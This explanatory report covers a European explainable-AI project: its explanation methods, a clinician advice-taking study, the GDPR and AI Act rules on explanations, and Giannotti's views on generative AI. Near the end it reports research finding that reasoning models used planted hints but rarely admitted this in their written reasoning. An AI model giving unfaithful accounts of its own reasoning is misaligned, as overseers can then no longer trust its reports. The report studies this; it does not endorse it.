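ILLUME needs a data set to train on and works only for tabular data. When the surrogate and the black box disagree on a case, ILLUME uses the explanation of the nearest case that received the same decision and on which the two agree. The paper calls this "perfect fidelity", but the explanation describes a different case. In the tests on artificial data with feature weights, the surrogate was right for 73% to 88% of cases, so such substitutions may be common.

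### Questions, sentences and a shared library

REASONX, a logic-programming tool by State, Ruggieri and Turini, is one of two extensions that change how people use LORE's rules. It treats the paths of a decision tree as constraints, and users can add their own. A loan applicant could ask for the smallest change that would get him the loan while keeping his age below 25 and raising his income by no more than 200. It would also be useful for him to learn that no such change exists.

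MAINLE turns the rules into natural language, which suits people who aren't used to reading inequalities. But a sentence can be fluent and still leave out a condition from the surrogate's rule, so a developer has to check the text against the rule as well as the rule against the black box.

The project also collected explanation methods in a public software library, XAI-Lib. According to CORDIS, the library runs the project's Watchdog platform, which includes quantitative measures for comparing algorithms. The original aims on KDD Lab's project page also included platforms where users would assess explanations and contribute data about decisions they had observed. The last periodic report describes only the benchmarking workspace.

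### Clinical advice with and without explanations

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues tested DoctorXAI's explanations on health workers in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (2022), which they presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They recruited 31 people online and analysed data from 28: 20 nurses, five doctors, a healthcare assistant, a dietetic assistant and an ambulance dispatcher.

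Each participant read a patient's history and estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the patient would soon have a heart attack. The participant then saw the prediction of Doctor AI, a neural network that other researchers had built, and gave a second estimate. Everyone did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with DoctorXAI's explanation, in random order. The explanation used blue for the diagnoses that mattered to the prediction and yellow for absent ones that would have changed it, and included a short written summary.

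The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The system predicted only yes or no, and the researchers counted yes as advice of 100%. A nurse who starts at 40%, receives advice of 100% and moves to 60% has a weight of (60 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.33. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The paper's version uses absolute values, so a nurse who moved from 40% down to 20% would also score 0.33, even though she moved away from the advice.

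The median weight was 0.31 with the explanation and 0 without it (p = 0.002), so at least half of the participants didn't change their estimate when they saw only the prediction. With the explanation, someone who started at 40% and gave the advice the median weight would have moved to about 59%.

The researchers' other predictions were not clearly supported. The explanation made no significant difference to participants' reported trust in the system (p = 0.881), the change in their confidence (p = 0.869) or their intention to use the system (p = 0.076). Participants who rated the explanation highly also reported more trust, with a correlation of 0.77, but most participants were dissatisfied with it. One doctor had expected it to make the decision easier but found that it "took a lot of time to interpret and synthesise". Others wanted a version in natural language or wanted to see the time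 between visits. Many comments, under both conditions, expressed fear that AI would replace human judgement.

The last periodic report on CORDIS describes tests of trust with more than 200 health professionals and links them to the CHI paper, but that paper's results come from 28 people, the number Giannotti also gives. The larger number presumably combines several studies, since CORDIS lists later papers on designing clinical decision support with its users and on trust in skin-lesion diagnosis. CORDIS doesn't break the larger number down, so that number is not further evidence for the 0.31.

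### Following advice and deciding well

The researchers chose only patients for whom the system had correctly predicted a heart attack, so moving towards its advice was always an improvement. They therefore could not detect over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. Panigutti and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that people followed an explanation they had a low opinion of, which may be a sign of over-reliance.

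The project's stated aim is "calibrated trust", which CORDIS describes as trust based on a clear grasp of what the system can and can't do. A calibrated user gives more weight to good advice than to bad. If explanations raise the weight to 0.31 for both, they make people more compliant without improving their calibration. At that weight, a nurse who correctly puts a patient's risk at 10% would raise the estimate to about 38% after wrong advice.

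Testing for this requires giving clinicians some wrong advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already done so in *Do as AI say*, where they showed physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes inaccurate. A similar study of explanations would present both accurate and inaccurate advice, each with and without an explanation. It should probably also include explanations with no real content, because the CHI study can't separate the effect of DoctorXAI's reasons from the effect of seeing any reasons at all.

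The results on decision quality are less encouraging than those on weight of advice. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The AI's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days, but this further drop was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from explanations, but most of the improvement came from the prediction, whereas in the CHI study the prediction alone hardly changed participants' judgments.

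Expertise also seems to affect how easily AI output sways people. In a dermatology study reported by the news site DHInsights, a language model's plausible explanations of ambiguous features could convince people without clinical knowledge, but trained clinicians were much harder to persuade when the explanation contradicted their own judgement. There is a hint of the same pattern in the CHI study, where participants who were less familiar with estimating heart attack risk gave more weight to a prediction without an explanation.

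## European law and Giannotti's public positions

When an algorithm rejects a loan application, the customer may learn the reason only if the law makes the lender explain. In her proposal, on CORDIS, Giannotti assumes that the law already does. She refers to the "right of explanation provisions" of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and promises a legal and ethical framework for applying the project's results to them. At the time, lawyers disagreed about whether the right existed.

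### A right in dispute

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. The dispute was about how three of its passages fit together:

- Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.
- Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the outcome.
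- Recital 71, in the preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

Recitals guide courts but create no rights by themselves. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi relied on this in a 2017 article, where they argued that the GDPR gives people no right to have an automated decision explained. They pointed out that Article 22's list of safeguards does not include an explanation, and they read Article 15 as covering how a system works in general, not why it reached a particular decision. On that reading, a bank could tell Giannotti's friend that it scores customers on their finances and address without mentioning the former owner of his house.

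Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people exercise their rights, such as the right to contest a decision. In 2021, *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* still described the existence of a right to explanation as disputed.

### The Vienna phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court found in October 2019, the month the XAI grant began, that this was not enough. The agency gave her nothing more,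 and the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, sided with the agency.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. A company can't refuse outright by citing trade secrets. It must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. CK's case then went back to the Austrian court, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

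The Court added that, for credit scores like CK's, a national court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactuals for this purpose in 2017, and LORE has produced them since 2018.

### Would LORE's rules be enough?

LORE's rules have the right form, but the "actually applied" condition is hard for them to meet. In tests, following the counterfactual rules changed the black box's decision only about 60% of the time. If the agency told CK that a different address would have got her the contract, but its model would still have rejected her, it would have described a principle it never applied. The agency could avoid this by testing every counterfactual on its own model and sending her only those that change the decision.

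The Court wants customers to understand which of their data the company used, but LORE's factual rule includes only the features on one path through its surrogate tree. The black box may have used others, so the agency would have to add a full list of inputs.

Actionability can also conflict with the main purpose of the right, which, according to the Court, is to let people contest the decision. If the agency held sex constant to keep its advice practical, CK would never learn whether a man with the same record would have got the contract.

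Giannotti's story of the house raises a further problem because the true explanation reveals the former owner's bad credit. If the bank objected to disclosing this, it would have to give the information to a court or authority, and the friend might receive only part of it.

CK may not have needed a method like LORE. An expert appointed by the Vienna court asked for the formula, CK's value on each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. That sounds like an ordinary points table, which people can read. If so, the model was a black box because the agency kept it secret, and the remedy was to disclose it.

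The GDPR's wording may still change. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported on 1 July that disagreement had delayed a vote on the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other EU laws.

### What the AI Act adds

The right in *Dun & Bradstreet* concerns decisions that a machine makes alone. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers systems that only support a human decision, if the Act classes them as high-risk. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) distinguishes three layers of duties. "Provider" here means the company that supplies the system, and "deployer" means the organisation that uses it.

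| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | provider | technical documentation of the system's design, logic, parameters and performance |
| Articles 13 and 14 | provider | instructions on the system's limits and on interpreting its outputs, and measures for human oversight |
| Article 86 | deployer | a clear and meaningful explanation, to the person affected, of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

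Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. Most diagnostic software instead counts as high-risk because it is a medical device. Patients would therefore usually not get an explanation under Article 86, although health was one of the project's priorities.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them six days before that date, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. For systems built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by the leasing federation Leaseurope. Article 86 is among the Act's remedies, outside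 the chapter on high-risk systems, so lawyers may argue that it already applies. But it depends on the high-risk classification, and for now the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

None of these articles prescribes an explanation method. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, a 2023 paper whose first author, Cecilia Panigutti, had developed DoctorXAI, analyses the draft Act. It argues that the Act neither requires explainable AI techniques nor bans black boxes, but pursues its aims through human oversight and transparency, including documentation. The Commission's original proposal had no equivalent of Article 86. The final Act does require an explanation in some cases, but lets the deployer decide how to produce it.

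Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which methods would serve best. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, and weighted each property by how firmly an article demands it (λ = 1 if mandatory, 0.75 if preferable, 0.5 if partial). Each group of properties gets the score

*w* = Σ λ · (rating/5) / Σ λ

and the method's total is the average over the groups. For Article 86, Anchor gets 0.70 for faithfulness and 1.00 for brevity. Its robustness score combines a 1 for stability and a 3 for resistance to manipulation, which is only a partial requirement: (1 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.33. The total is 0.68, second to SHAP's 0.80.

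LORE is not among the ten methods, and the most similar one is Anchor. Anchor rates poorly on stability, where LORE_sa did much better in the Pisa group's tests. If Anchor's stability rating were 3 instead of 1, its total would be 0.77. But the ratings are judgments that Sovrano and colleagues made by revising first drafts from ChatGPT, so small differences mean little. For the technical documentation, they exclude methods that explain only single decisions, which would rule out LORE but probably not GLocalX.

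### The project's legal and privacy work

The last periodic report on CORDIS states that the project worked with legal and ethical experts and helped establish explainability requirements for systems under the AI Act. It cites four works by number without identifying them, and none of the titles in the project's publication list mentions the Act. The closest matches are a primer on black boxes and discrimination published in an Italian law yearbook, a review of ethical considerations in explainability research, and an ethical impact assessment of selling life insurance to Titanic passengers.

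Panigutti and Laura State, who had both written papers for the project, worked more directly on the legal requirements. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) maps the law's demands on explanations to technical ones, and Sovrano and colleagues drew on its method. The group and its former members therefore contributed to the debate about how to comply with the Act. It is much less clear that they influenced the Act's text, and according to Panigutti's analysis, the draft did not require the use of their methods.

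The privacy work is better documented, and it complicates the case for explanations. In *Evaluating the privacy exposure of interpretable global explainers* (2022), Francesca Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti used membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to infer from a model's answers whether a person's record was in its training data. If the training data came from patients with one disease, correctly guessing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. The researchers found that decision trees used as global surrogates increased exposure to these attacks.

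*Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers* (Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti, 2025) extended the test to local explanations with a framework called REVEAL. Both global and local explanations could endanger the privacy of people in the training data, but global ones carried a significantly higher risk. This matters for the AI Act's technical documentation, which must describe the whole model. Providers can limit the danger by showing that description only to the authorities. Publishing a list of global rules, as a bank might want to do for transparency, is riskier.

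### The 2023 letter on foundation models

In November 2023, negotiations on the AI Act stalled over foundation models, large models such as GPT-4 that other companies adapt for their own products. In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed regulating these models only through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself.

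On 26 November, researchers responded with an open letter, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*. The first individual signatories are Giannotti and Pedreschi, followed by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers who have warned about the technology's risks. Guidotti, Monreale and Italy's main AI association also signed.

The signatories wanted binding rules for the makers of foundation models. They called the technology partly immature and listed its faults, including undisclosed training data, unpredictable errors and answers that are hard to explain. They also argued on economic grounds that, without such rules, small companies building products on other companies' models would bear the whole responsibility for making those products comply with the Act, despite having no control over the models. A small company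 could try to get guarantees by contract, but it would have little leverage over a company like OpenAI.

The letter rejects voluntary codes because nobody can punish a breach. It asks the Italian government to "continue" working for clear rules, although Italy had just backed the opposite proposal.

Six technology industry associations argued against such rules a day later in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023). They wanted the Act to regulate uses according to risk, whatever the technology, and objected that labels such as "highly capable" were not clearly linked to danger. They also thought new copyright duties did not belong in the Act. But they agreed that model makers should inform companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits, which was part of what the letter's signatories wanted for small firms.

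Negotiators reached a deal in December, and the final Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them, inform the developers who build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can impose fines, and a voluntary code of practice remains one way to show compliance. These rules are close to what the letter asked for, though many others were lobbying for the same thing. None of the duties requires a company to explain an individual output.

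### Giannotti on generative AI

Giannotti gave her views in an undated interview with the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, a Milan foundation for responsible innovation. The interview probably dates from late 2023 or soon after, because she mentions the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI as recent.

Giannotti wants AI to improve people's ability to decide without replacing them. She envisions users who can ask why the system recommended one thing and not another, see how uncertain it is, and contest its answer. She said the project's trials with experts had confirmed that explanations make it easier for people to change or confirm their opinion, and concluded that explainable AI protects their critical thinking. The clinician study doesn't support that conclusion, because it included no wrong advice.

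Giannotti called it irresponsible to put ChatGPT on the market. In her view, it was not robust, and nobody knew a reliable and transparent way to prevent deceptive uses. She rejected the idea that technology can't be stopped, citing catalytic converters and seat belts, and argued that Europe could keep unreliable products out of its market. The comparison shows that governments can impose safety rules on an industry, but seat belts were a known remedy, and she had argued that none was known for generative models.

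She also warned that the public might not adopt such an immature technology. By 2025, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users.

In the video interview *Cosa ci dice sull'IA l'enciclica "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026), Carra asked her about Pope Leo XIV's encyclical, presented on 15 May 2026. Giannotti discussed the risks of large language models, the importance of regulation and education, and an "ecology of knowledge" that would lead to more sustainable and varied kinds of AI.

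### Can anyone explain a language model's output?

In the Bassetti interview, Giannotti said that models like ChatGPT were "for now" so complex that nobody could explain why they generated a given output. She said, for example, that we would never know why a chatbot specialised in Dante gives the answers it does. She added that the big companies had no interest in opening the black box.

Later research has made both statements too strong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using a more readable substitute for parts of the model, they found that it activated features for Texas before it arrived at Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the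 Texas step helped cause the original answer.

The method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The readable substitute is a surrogate, as in LORE, so it raises the same question of fidelity. The work also requires specialists with access to the model's internals, so it is far from an explanation that a customer like CK could use.

Asking the model for its reasons is easier but unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints in test questions and examined the cases where the model used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

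Giannotti now applies explanation methods to language models. *Seeing All Sides* (2026), which she wrote with Benedetta Muscato and colleagues, tests how well four models capture people's disagreements over tasks such as recognising hate speech, and uses explainability methods to examine the models' faithfulness.

The difficulty of the explanation also depends on the model's task. If a bank used a language model only to answer "grant" or "deny" to loan applications in a table, LORE could treat it like any other classifier, though tens of thousands of queries per explanation would be expensive. A generated paragraph about Dante is harder to explain, because it could have turned out differently in countless ways and a counterfactual rule needs a specific alternative outcome.
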